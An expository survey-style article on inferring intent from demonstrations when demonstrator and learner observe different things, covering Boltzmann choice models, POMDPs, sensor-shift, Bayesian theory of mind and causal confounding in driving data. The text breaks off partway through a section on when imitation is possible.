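# Inferring intent when demonstrator and learner observe different things

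## Who sees what: the problem and the concepts it needs

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task, or infers what someone wants, by observing how that person acts. Most methods assume that the person and the system observe the same things, but often they don't. Suppose a woman walks past the bus stop outside her flat each morning and boards at another stop ten minutes away. She dislikes the walk, but a notice on her phone has told her that roadworks have closed the nearer stop. A neighbour who sees everything she does from a window, but doesn't know about the closure, concludes that she enjoys walking. This is a misattribution of motive, because the neighbour attributes to her preferences a choice she made because of information the neighbour lacks.

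People explaining someone else's behaviour cite desires more, and beliefs less, than people explaining their own. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007) sorted the reasons people gave for ordinary behaviour into beliefs ("the plants were dry") and desires. In their first study, people explaining their own actions gave an average of 0.90 belief reasons and 0.56 desire reasons, while people explaining someone else's gave 0.32 belief reasons and 0.74 desire reasons. Over nine studies, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations. Malle and his co-authors think that an observer can guess a desire from general social rules, whereas a belief often depends on particulars that only the actor has. Knowing the actor well was apparently not enough to close the gap. It closed in only one study, and the psychologists suspect that the observers in that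 study also wanted the actor to look good. The studies counted the reasons people gave without checking whether they were true, so they show a tilt towards desires but not how often the explanations are wrong.

### Copying what someone does, inferring what someone wants

The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour serves as evidence, and the learner is the system that draws conclusions from it. At each moment the world is in some state $s$ and the demonstrator takes an action $a$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $r(s,a)$ puts a number on how good an action is in a state, and a good policy is one that collects a high expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less:

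$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right], \quad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Behaviour cloning treats the recording as a set of worked examples, each pairing an observation with the action the demonstrator took. The learner fits a policy that predicts the action from the observation, for instance by maximising $\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN project among the field's earliest successes. In that project, a small neural network learned to steer a vehicle from images of 30 by 32 pixels.

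Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks instead for the reward function that would make the recorded behaviour sensible. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as the difference between learning how an expert solves a task and learning why the expert behaves that way. Knowing why is useful because it carries over to new circumstances. When the roadworks end, a cloned policy keeps walking to the far stop, while a learner with the right reward function takes the near one. A learner with the neighbour's reward function also keeps walking to the far stop, because that reward function favours it.

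In their textbook form, both methods use only one description of the world. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis define the expert's policy as a map from the environment's states to actions, and the learner must approximate it from data expressed in the same states.

### The Boltzmann model of choice

To reason backwards from behaviour to reward, a learner needs an assumption about how reward produces behaviour, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) terms the behavioural model. Perfect optimality is too strict, since one slip by the demonstrator would rule out the true reward. The usual substitute makes better options exponentially more likely. In the version of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a person who faces a set of options $C$ picks option $c$ with probability

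$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimum. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes this Boltzmann model as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still builds on it and credits it partly to Luce's 1959 work. For choices between two options, the model is called Bradley–Terry (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Jeon and colleagues justify the model on the grounds that, among all the ways of choosing whose average reward is within a fixed distance of the best, the Boltzmann distribution has maximum entropy and so makes the fewest further assumptions.

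The learner then uses Bayes' rule to infer $r$ from the choice $c$: $P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)\,P(r)$. The bus stop example shows what happens when the learner is missing a fact. Suppose that catching the bus is worth 10 units, and that the ten-minute walk adds 2 for someone who likes walking and subtracts 2 for someone who does not. The neighbour, who thinks both stops are open, compares 10 for the near stop with 12 or 8 for the far one. With $\beta = 1$, someone who likes walking would choose the far stop with probability 0.88, and someone who does not would choose it with probability 0.12. If the neighbour starts from even odds, seeing her choose the far stop once raises the probability that she likes walking from 50 to 88 per cent, and seeing it on three mornings raises it above 99.7 per cent.

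Once the closure is taken into account, the near stop is worth nothing, and she chooses the far stop with probability above 0.999 whatever she thinks of walking. Her choice therefore carries almost no information about her tastes, and the right estimate after three mornings is still about 50 per cent. The extra data only made the neighbour more confident in a wrong conclusion.

The neighbour's mistake is in $C$, the set of options, which includes one that does not exist. The woman is behaving sensibly. Assuming she is less rational, by lowering $\beta$, would only delay the mistake. At $\beta = 0.5$ each morning multiplies the odds in favour of "likes walking" by 2.7 rather than 7.4, so the neighbour reaches the same wrong conclusion a few days later. Jeon and colleagues point out that a learner may get the options wrong, since nobody writes them down in a demonstration.

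Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) object more generally to explaining odd behaviour as random noise. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, they argue that people depart from the optimum systematically, partly because of persistent false beliefs, and that a model which treats these departures as noise will infer the wrong preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that noisy rationality is too narrow to cover the ways in which people fail to act optimally. Random noise averages out over many observations, but the effect of a closed stop on the data persists.

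### Beliefs, and a world seen in part

The natural repair is to put the demonstrator's information into the model. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an idea that *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) traces to Åström's work of 1965, does this by separating the state of the world from what anyone senses of it. An observation function $\omega(o \mid s)$ gives the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$. Because a single observation rarely settles the state, a policy in a POMDP acts on the whole history of observations and actions. A belief $b(s)$, the probability that the agent assigns to each state, condenses that history, and Bayes' rule updates it:

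$$b_{\text{new}}(s) \propto \omega(o \mid s)\, b(s).$$

If the world changes between observations, the agent first works out how its old belief would have changed. Suppose the woman starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the near stop is closed, and her phone shows a closure notice for 95 per cent of closed stops and 0.1 per cent of open ones. Seeing the notice raises her estimate to 98 per cent. Her choice depends on expected reward under her belief, $P(a \mid b) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[r(s,a)])$, and the far stop's expected reward is 7.8 units higher even though she dislikes the walk. The neighbour, who has no notice, still puts the chance of closure at 5 per cent.

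IRL was slow to account for this. According to Osa and colleagues, it usually assumes that the expert observes the full state of the world. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, extended the classical algorithms to demonstrators who see only part of the state, though the heavy computation limited them to fairly simple benchmark problems. A more important limitation here is that the learner must know what the demonstrator's view was. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learner receives either the demonstrator's policy or the demonstrator's starting belief along with the full sequence of observations and actions, from which it can reconstruct every later belief. In the bus example, that amounts to giving the neighbour the woman's phone.

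A demonstrator's mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to actions can lead the learner to infer the wrong reward, just as mistaken beliefs about the world's state can. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) considers users whose actions are nearly optimal for the dynamics they imagine but poor for the real ones. Standard IRL assumes that the imagined and real dynamics are the same, so it learns an incorrect reward from these users. The paper proposes estimating the imagined dynamics first.

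### Three sets of sensors

So far there have been two viewpoints, hers and the neighbour's. A machine that has to act on what it learned adds a third. Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, give each viewpoint its own variable. The world is in state $X$. The demonstrator observes $Y_D$ and acts on that alone, by a policy $\pi_D(A \mid Y_D)$. The instruments that record the demonstrator produce $Y_S$, where S stands for spectator. Once deployed, the trained agent receives $Y_T$ from its own sensors. If someone trained a delivery robot on film shot from the neighbour's window, $Y_D$ would include the notice on the phone, $Y_S$ would be the film, and $Y_T$ would be what the robot's camera records at street level.

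Standard methods assume that $Y_D = Y_S = Y_T = X$, which Etesami and Geiger call the classical case. This case is easy because dividing the recorded frequencies of states, actions and outcomes $Z$ gives both the demonstrator's policy, $p(a \mid x)$, and the effect of each action, $p(z \mid a, x)$.

When the sensors differ, the consequences depend on where the difference lies. A variable in $Y_D$ but not in $Y_S$ is missing from the evidence. If it also influences the outcome, it is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the action and its result, like an indicator light that aerial film of a motorway fails to capture. A variable in $Y_D$ but not in $Y_T$ is privileged information, which the learner will lack when it acts, even if the recording is complete. Film of the woman's phone screen would make her motive clear, but a robot without a phone still couldn't tell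 on which days to walk on.

### How the two sides can differ

Etesami and Geiger cite a 2009 survey by Argall and colleagues, which had already treated differences between sensors as a mapping between what the demonstrator experiences and what the recording holds. Osa and colleagues gave a fuller list of the possible differences in 2018. The expert may have only a partial view of the system's state, the expert's own control inputs or what the learner observes. The learner may have only a partial view of the state, the expert's observations, the expert's control inputs or its own control inputs. To illustrate the danger, they describe a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot cannot sense. The robot then learns to make the same detour even when there is no obstacle.

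The list records what each party may miss, but predicting the resulting error requires comparing the parties. To make this comparison exact, let $Y_L$ be what the learner senses, either while watching or while acting. We then ask whether one could compute $Y_L$ from $Y_D$, or $Y_D$ from $Y_L$.

If $Y_L$ follows from $Y_D$ but not the reverse, **the demonstrator knows more**. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) treats this case as typical. *Reinformed Dreamer* uses an "informed POMDP", which builds this asymmetry in. The state generates information $i$, which is available only in training, and the observation $o$ available in execution depends on the state only through $i$, so $o$ reveals nothing about the state that $i$ does not. A learner that clones the demonstrator in this case faces an imitation gap, the difference between the demonstrator's policy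 and the best copy that the learner's observations allow. *Racing the Clock* (2026) describes the gap by averaging the demonstrator's actions over whatever the learner cannot observe. The simulated tasks in *RAIL* (2026) are designed to make the gap irreducible.

If $Y_D$ follows from $Y_L$ but not the reverse, **the learner knows more**. Evans and colleagues describe a walker who takes a long route past a noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. The observer knows that the noodle shop is closed, but the walker may not. An observer who assumes the walker knows this too has to conclude that the long route itself appealed to the walker. If the observer allows for a false belief, the walk becomes evidence that the walker wanted noodles.

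If the demonstrator's and the learner's observations can each be derived from the other, **both know the same through different instruments**, as with two thermometers marked in Celsius and Fahrenheit. No information is lost in principle, but the learner still has to find the conversion, which can be hard between two cameras. Third-person imitation, in which the learner works from a viewpoint other than the one it acts from, belongs here as long as neither view hides anything relevant that the other shows. *Learning from Observation* (2025) lists it alongside differences in bodies and in physical dynamics. Those differences raise separate problems, since a robot arm may see exactly what a person sees and still be unable to move the same way.

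Often the demonstrator and the learner each observe something the other does not. Osa and colleagues note that a human expert may have much richer senses than a robot, while the robot may record more accurately and at a higher rate.

The demonstrator and learner may sense the world differently, and **the recording may also omit the demonstrator's actions**. When a person teaches a robot arm by guiding it by hand, the recording often contains the arm's positions $[x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T]$ but not the motor commands that would reproduce them. Learning from such recordings is called observation-only learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call it implicit imitation and divide their survey primarily by whether actions are recorded.

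### What goes wrong, and whether anything could have gone better

What the learner gets wrong because of such a gap depends on how it learns. A cloned policy learns a wrong habit, like the robot's detour, while IRL infers a wrong motive. A learner that estimates the effects of actions may credit an action with a result that an unseen cause produced.

The other is whether any method could have done better with the same observations. Sometimes the answer is yes, even though the sensors differ. If the learner knows how the spectator's readings relate to the demonstrator's, Etesami and Geiger show that the recorded frequencies obey

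$$p(a, y_S) = \sum_{y_D} p(y_S \mid y_D)\, p(a, y_D),$$

a set of linear equations for the unknown $p(a, y_D)$, and hence for the demonstrator's policy. With as many independent equations as unknowns there is one solution, and the policy can be recovered exactly from noisy or distorted readings. With fewer, a whole range of policies may fit the data equally well, and the choice among them has to come from somewhere else. (IRL has some ambiguity of this kind even when everyone sees everything, since many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The gap in observation adds to it.)

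The neighbour's case is mixed. Suppose the neighbour starts by allowing a 5 per cent chance that the near stop is closed and that the woman knows it. The probability that she likes walking still climbs at first, to 84 per cent after one morning and 93 per cent after three. But someone who merely likes walking would, at $\beta = 1$, take the near stop about one day in eight, and she never does. The probability therefore falls to 59 per cent after thirty mornings and 51 per cent after sixty. This method is better, but it leaves the neighbour unsure about her tastes. No method could learn more from that window while the stop stays closed, because once the closure is known, all sixty mornings together shift the odds about her tastes by only 2 per cent. One morning with the stop known to be open would shift them more than sevenfold.

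## A walker looking for a food truck: separating what people want from what they can see

The neighbour could not have known about the notice on the woman's phone. It is often easier to work out what a passer-by can see, because an observer who knows where the buildings stand can tell which views they block. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested how people use such knowledge.

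In the main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks: Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The campus has two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck. The question is which food he likes best.

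The walker ended up at the Korean truck after turning down the only other truck on campus. People who watched the animation still judged that he wanted Mexican food most, although no Mexican truck appears in it. They also judged that he had expected to find one behind the building. That would explain why he went to look there and then, if Korean was his second choice, came back.

### Inferring belief and desire together

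Baker and colleagues propose that people have a rough theory of how others see, believe, want and act, and that they run it backwards from the action. Their computer model of this, BToM (for Bayesian theory of mind), follows on from work on joint inference by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. It treats the walker as an agent in a POMDP. In a single step, the world is in state $s$, the walker receives observation $o$, his belief changes from $b_0$ to $b_1$, and he takes action $a$ in pursuit of reward $r$. The watcher sees the action and computes

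$$P(b_0, b_1, r, o, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, r)\; P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\; \omega(o \mid s)\; P(b_0, r, s).$$

The first factor is the Boltzmann model of choice, with a small penalty for each step the walker takes. The observation function $\omega$ returns everything in the walker's line of sight, and $P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)$ updates his belief by Bayes' rule. The last factor is the watcher's prior over the walker's beliefs, his tastes and the world. For a longer walk, the model repeats the calculation at each step.

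For comparison, Baker and colleagues built a second model, TrueBelief, which assumes that the walker always knows the true state of the world. An example with invented numbers shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the student's favourite food is worth 10 units to him, his second choice 6 and his last choice 2, and the watcher considers all six rankings equally likely. Walking subtracts 1 unit to reach the Korean truck, 2 more to continue to the corner, and from there either 1 to reach the far spot or 2 to go back. Before he looks, the student is practically certain that the far spot holds the Mexican truck, or the Lebanese truck, or nothing, and the watcher gives each belief a probability of one third. The student makes two choices, both with $\beta = 1$. He first chooses whether to go to the corner, which he values by the best option he expects to have there. Once he has seen the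 Lebanese truck, he chooses whether to turn back.

Take a student who ranks Mexican first and Korean second. If he expects the Mexican truck, the trip round the corner looks worth 6 to him and the Korean truck 5, so he makes the trip with probability 0.73. He then turns back with probability 0.95, which gives the whole walk a probability of 0.70. If the same student already knows that the Lebanese truck is there, the walk has a probability of only 0.017. Doing this for every combination of ranking and belief, and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent, gives the joint posterior:

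| Expected in the far spot | Korean is favourite | Mexican is favourite | Lebanese is favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican truck | 4.1% | 82.4% | under 0.1% |
| Lebanese truck | 4.1% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Nothing | 4.1% | 2.0% | under 0.1% |

The columns add up to an 87 per cent probability that Mexican is the student's favourite, against 12 per cent for Korean. A watcher who assumes that the student sees everything uses only the row in which the student expects the Lebanese truck. That row, once rescaled, gives Korean 56 per cent, Mexican 35 and Lebanese 8, so this watcher infers that Korean is the favourite. The watcher learns almost nothing about Mexican food, since a student who knows that the Mexican truck is absent can't show what he thinks of it. The watcher also has to treat the detour as a mistake that someone who prefers Korean food would make less than 2 per cent of the time.

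### How well the model predicts people's judgements

In the first experiment, 16 participants from MIT watched short animations of the walker that showed how much of the campus he could see at each step. They used seven-point scales to rate how much he liked each truck and what he had originally believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues created 78 scenarios by varying the trucks present, the layout, the starting point and the path, and analysed the 73 that made sense for a rational walker.

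The second experiment reversed the problem. Its 176 online participants knew that the walker preferred the Afghani food cart to the Burmese and the Burmese to the Colombian, and that either of his two favourites might be closed. They saw only his path and had to work out where each cart stood. In one scenario, he sees the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, and returns north. Participants concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani in the west and the Colombian in the east. If the Colombian cart had been in the west, he would have continued east to look for the Afghani cart, so the Afghani cart must have been in the west but closed.

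The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and the average human ratings on scenarios that Baker and colleagues held out from fitting. NoCost is a version of BToM in which walking takes no effort. MotionHeuristic uses the direction of movement and doesn't model mental states.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
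| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief was bound to fail on beliefs, but it also did worse on desires. Even an observer who only wants to know someone's desires therefore needs to model that person's beliefs. The simple motion rule did about as well as BToM on beliefs, so an observer can apparently infer a good deal about what someone expects to find from the direction in which he sets off.

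The result for desires is less fine-grained than a correlation of 0.91 suggests. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and returns", and within a type, BToM's predictions about desires barely correlated with people's ratings. More importantly, the walkers were animations with no real tastes, so the experiments show that BToM interprets behaviour as people do, but not that people are right. Baker and colleagues suspect that people may overestimate how rational others are outside simple settings like walking to lunch.

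People do at least benefit from making such inferences. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had 222 people play a treasure hunt in which one of several wizards held an amulet they needed. At each step a player could move, or take a smaller penalty to watch another player who knew where the amulet was but might be after a different treasure. People mostly watched when they were likely to learn something useful from the other player's route, and stopped once they no longer could. A model that inferred the other player's goal and weighed the penalty for watching predicted how long people watched, with a correlation of 0.83. The model averaged 37 steps per game and people averaged 38, while a version that assumed the other player wanted the same treasure averaged 44.

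### When a strange taste and a false belief fit equally well

The illustration left out another explanation for the student's detour, which is that he likes walking round the building. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, explain why behaviour alone can't rule this out. In the Boltzmann model, the appeal of an action is

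$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the person believes the action will lead to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is how good things look from there. Choices reveal only differences in appeal: with $\beta = 1$, $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a' \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$. The corner might appeal to the student because the walk is pleasant, which raises $r$, or because he thinks the Mexican truck is probably there, which raises the sum. If both give the same $Q$, they predict the same behaviour, and watching him make the same choice a thousand times won't help.

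Rawat and Rust calculate that a problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 321 unknowns in its rewards, beliefs and discount factor, but that knowing the full policy gives only 20 numbers to infer them from. One can always fit any behaviour perfectly, without explaining it, by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it.

Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption is weaker than TrueBelief because the student can be unsure about the far spot, but he still can't be wrong about the odds.

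In the vegetarian café example of Evans and colleagues, the shorter route to the café passes a doughnut shop. A walker who takes the long way may not have known that the noodle shop was closed, may have been avoiding temptation, or may like the route. Their model combines preferences, beliefs, weakness for immediate rewards and random error. When 40 people wrote their own explanations of this walk, the three most common kinds were also the three that ranked highest in the model.

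Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more pessimistic result. If the learner doesn't know how a person turns preferences into actions, it can't determine those preferences from any amount of behaviour in any number of environments. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because this doesn't distinguish the true account from others that would lead the learner to act very badly by the person's standards. They conclude that the learner needs some assumptions about rationality that observation can't provide. BToM makes such an assumption, namely that people take efficient routes to what they want, given what they have seen. This seems safe for someone walking to lunch, but less so for, say, human raters with false beliefs about what an AI system did.

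### What can tell them apart

Once a watcher accepts an assumption of that kind, further evidence can help. Baker and colleagues imagine a wall with a window that the student can look through but not climb through. If the window is closer than the corner, BToM predicts that he will sometimes go to the window first, whereas someone who just enjoys the walk has no reason to. It would also help to watch him on a day when he can see the far spot from his office. If the Lebanese truck is there, a student hoping for Mexican food has no reason to go round the building.

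Where someone looks and what he does right afterwards are also evidence. In some animations, the walker paused briefly when the far spot came into view, and the clip ended there. If a truck was parked in the spot, participants took the pause as a weak sign that it wasn't the one he wanted.

Repeated choices help most when the circumstances change between them. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two environments determines the person's rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. This assumes that the watcher knows the person's beliefs. Counting choices can mislead. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people a walker who went to a doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once, and 54 per cent inferred that he preferred the café. Because their model allowed for temptation, it gave that preference a probability of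 59 per cent. Neither figure is far from even, but leaving temptation out of the model leads to the conclusion that he prefers doughnuts.

A person's uncertainty can even help an observer infer what they want. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions and proves that the more uncertain they are, the easier it is to learn how the person weighs one kind of mistake against the other. A doctor who treats a patient who is almost certainly ill reveals little about how she weighs a missed illness against needless treatment. She reveals much more by treating a patient with a 30 per cent chance of being ill, provided the observer knows that she judged the chance to be 30 per cent.

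If the watcher already knows what someone wants, behaviour can reveal beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. We can reasonably assume that servers want to win, so where they serve shows how they think each direction affects their chances.

### Mistaken ideas of how things move

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine use known goals in the same way to study people who misjudge what their actions will do. They first watch a person perform several practice tasks with known rewards, and search for the imagined dynamics that make the person's actions most likely. Then they hold those dynamics fixed and infer what the person wants in a new task. A single practice task is not enough, because the belief that every action leads straight to the target would explain anything the person did.

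In a simulated grid world, this method learned a user's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics, and IRL then used those beliefs to recover the user's rewards. Estimating rewards and dynamics at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

Reddy and his co-authors then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that they imagined a slower game than the real one. The software then used this inference to work out what a player expected each key press to do, and took the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often, and their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from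 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Nobody can directly observe the physics a player imagines, so this improvement is the main evidence that the estimate was right. The evidence is indirect because the assistance also made the spacecraft 30 per cent slower on average, and slower flight may be easier regardless of what the player believes. The method also assumes that a person's mistaken beliefs don't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who are still improving, and proves that some ways of inferring their preferences have guarantees, while in other cases no guarantee is possible.

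### Robots that keep track of what a person has seen

A robot that works next to someone can often estimate what that person sees, and it can also ask. *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) describes a humanoid robot, Leonardo, that did both. Leonardo kept one record of its own beliefs about the objects around it and another of its teacher's. The software converted the position of anything Leonardo observed to the teacher's point of view, and added it to the teacher's record only if no barrier stood in the way and it lay within a cone in front of the teacher. If a button turned off behind a barrier, Leonardo's own record changed, but the teacher's still listed the button as on.

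In the demonstration, a teacher wanted Leonardo to learn to turn on all four buttons. Barriers hid the two blue ones from her but not from the robot. She pressed the green button, and later the other one she could see, and thought the task was complete. Leonardo could see that the blue buttons were still off, and a robot with only its own record would have concluded that they weren't part of the task. Leonardo compared the goal that fitted the teacher's record ("turn on any button") with the one that fitted its own ("turn on the buttons we can both see"). The goals differed on the blue buttons, so it pointed at one of them with a questioning look. The teacher removed the barrier and confirmed that the blue buttons were part of the task.

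This was one worked example in a very simple setting, and Breazeal and colleagues report no comparison with a robot that lacked the second record. But asking is an effective way to resolve the ambiguity, because one answer settled what the demonstrations left open.

Twenty years later, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, extended the two-record approach to a whole house. In their simulation, a person returns home to find that most of the objects have moved, and walks through the rooms while a robot follows. The robot uses the direction of the person's torso to estimate which objects they have seen, because head angles are unreliable at room distance, and it guesses the person's path whenever it loses sight of them. Its estimates of where the person thought the objects were had an error of about 0.36 metres per object. Perfect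 object detection and tracking did not reduce this error, so the robot's vision was not the main cause.

However, the simulated person, unlike real people, noticed everything in view. Kolb and colleagues note that nobody has yet collected data on where people in a household believe things are. Their robot also infers a person's beliefs only from what she could have seen. If she walks confidently to an empty shelf, the robot doesn't use this as evidence that she expected to find something there.

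Other recent systems do use actions, often with a language model in place of BToM's explicit planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot see a construction from different sides. For each structure the person might be trying to build, a language model predicts what they would do and compares the prediction with what they did. *UserHarness* (2026) applies a similar check to household searches, where someone who believes they haven't found what they need should keep looking.

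The accuracy of such systems depends on tracking who has seen what. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) sets out strict rules for this in its household stories. Moving an object doesn't change the belief of someone who is out of the room. A person who finds the expected place empty no longer knows where the object is, but doesn't conclude that it has gone.

A robot can know exactly what a person has seen and still have to guess what they want. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), David leaves a mug on the kitchen table, Mia puts it in the dishwasher, and David comes back and looks around. The robot infers that he is looking for the mug and brings it to him. David probably thinks the mug is still on the table, since he last saw it there, but looking around a kitchen is weak evidence that he wants it. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) waits until a false belief gets in someone's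 way, for instance when David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is. By then, his failed search is evidence of both what he wants and where he thought it was.

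## Highway footage without the tail light

Footage from a camera above a motorway leaves out some of what drivers react to, so a learner can't use it to keep track of what they have seen. A robot that shares a kitchen with someone can keep track of what that person has seen because it sees most of the same objects.

For *The highD Dataset* (2018), Krajewski, Bock and colleagues filmed German motorways near Cologne from a hovering drone. They recorded 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours and used software to extract each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. Drivers could hardly see the drone, and from above no vehicle hides another. The team also positioned the drone to show as little as possible of the vehicles' sides, which makes positions easier to measure. But the data contain no brake lights or indicators. These lights are hidden confounders, because drivers respond to them and they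 are also connected with what happens next.

### What braking seems to cause

Etesami and Geiger imagine a driver in the fast lane coming up behind a car in the slow lane. In their simplified scene, whenever the slower car's indicator comes on, the faster driver brakes and the slower car then pulls out. When the indicator stays off, neither happens.

Suppose the indicator comes on in 10 per cent of such encounters. The footage then shows the slower car pulling out every time the driver behind brakes, and never otherwise. A learner that treats this correlation as causal concludes that braking makes the other car pull out and that accelerating keeps it in its lane. A self-driving car that acted on this would accelerate even when the car ahead was indicating, and hit it as it pulled out.

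Researchers on causality write $do(a)$ for an action that someone imposes from outside, whatever would normally have prompted it. In this notation the footage gives

$$P(\text{pulls out} \mid \text{brake}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{pulls out} \mid \text{accelerate}) = 0,$$

while the true effects are

$$P(\text{pulls out} \mid do(\text{brake})) = P(\text{pulls out} \mid do(\text{accelerate})) = 0.1.$$

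*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes the same mistake with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a learner that doesn't observe the season may conclude that raising prices increases sales.

### What the clone does without the light

A learner might avoid all questions about effects and simply copy the driver. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, show that this can fail just as badly. In their example, a driver follows another car and watches its tail light. Every variable is either 0 or 1. $Z$ stands for the positions and speeds of the two cars, $L$ for the tail light, $X$ for the driver's acceleration and $Y$ for the reward. $U$ is an unrecorded influence on the light, such as what the driver in front intends. $Z$ and $U$ are independent fair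 coin flips, and the rest follows from

$$L = Z \oplus U, \qquad X = Z \oplus \neg L, \qquad Y = X \oplus Z \oplus L.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, and $\neg$ swaps 0 and 1. The driver therefore chooses $X = 1$ when $Z$ and $L$ agree, and $X = 0$ when they differ. The four equally likely cases are:

| $Z$ | $U$ | $L$ | Driver's $X$ | Reward for $X=0$ | Reward for $X=1$ |
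|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The driver picks the rewarded action every time and earns 1. The drone records only $Z$ and $X$. For each value of $Z$, the driver chooses $X = 1$ in one of the two cases. A clone that fits the footage perfectly therefore chooses $X = 1$ with probability 0.5 whatever the value of $Z$, and earns 0.5 on average.

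No other policy based on $Z$ does better. Suppose that a policy chooses $X = 1$ with probability $p$ when $Z = 0$. Half the time $X = 1$ is right, and half the time $X = 0$ is, so the expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same calculation holds for $Z = 1$. Always accelerating and never accelerating each earn 0.5. A larger network or more footage would not help, because the loss comes from not seeing the tail light rather than from how the learner fits the data. A learner that could see both $Z$ and $L$ would earn 1.

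The example is balanced so that every policy does equally badly, but in Etesami and Geiger's scene the clone does worse than it has to. It brakes in a random 10 per cent of encounters, so it fails to brake for nine out of ten cars that indicate. A car that had the same sensors but always braked would avoid all of these crashes. However, a recording of what drivers did doesn't show how much worse a crash is than a late arrival.

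Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) make this point with another version of the drone example in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is the distance between two cars multiplied by an unknown constant $\alpha$. The footage would be identical whether $\alpha$ were positive or negative, so it can't show which policy is best. The usual solution is to assume that the driver is good and try to match the driver's performance.

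### When copying can still work

Zhang and colleagues work out exactly when a learner can match the driver. They start from a diagram with an arrow from each variable to everything it directly influences. In the tail-light example, arrows run from $Z$ to $L$, $X$ and $Y$, from $L$ to $X$ and $Y$, and from $X$ to $Y$. They call the driver's performance "imitable" if the learner can compute, from the recording, a policy whose rewards have the same distribution as the driver's. This has to hold for every set of equations that fits the diagram.

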